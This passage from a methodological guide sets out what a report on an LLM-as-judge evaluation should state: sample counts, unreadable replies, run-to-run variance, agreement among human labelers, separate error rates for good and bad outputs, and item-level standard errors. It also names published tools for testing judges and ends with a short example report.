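- The number of items and the number of samples per item, given separately, and how the evaluator combined the samples and treated ties.
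- How many replies the software could not read and what it did with them, as Yang and colleagues recommend.
- How often verdicts changed between identical runs and, for pairwise comparisons, when the answers swapped places. For a vote, Yang and colleagues also ask for the correlation between the samples' errors.
- How many items people labeled, how well those people agreed with each other, whether they saw the judge's verdicts, and whether anyone used the labels to improve the prompt.
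- The judge's error rates for good and bad outputs separately, since a single accuracy figure can hide a lenient judge.
- Standard errors that treat items, not calls, as the independent units. For comparisons, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends also reporting the average difference between the systems on the same questions, its standard error and the correlation between their scores.

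Published tools can help with some of this. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) provides software for testing a judge before use. *Skewed Score*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is a statistical framework that estimates a judge's biases in the same analysis that compares the systems.

For task A, the key part of such a report could be two sentences: "The judge graded each of 500 answers once. On 50 hand-labeled answers not used to write the criteria, it passed 36 of the 38 good ones and 4 of the 12 bad ones."
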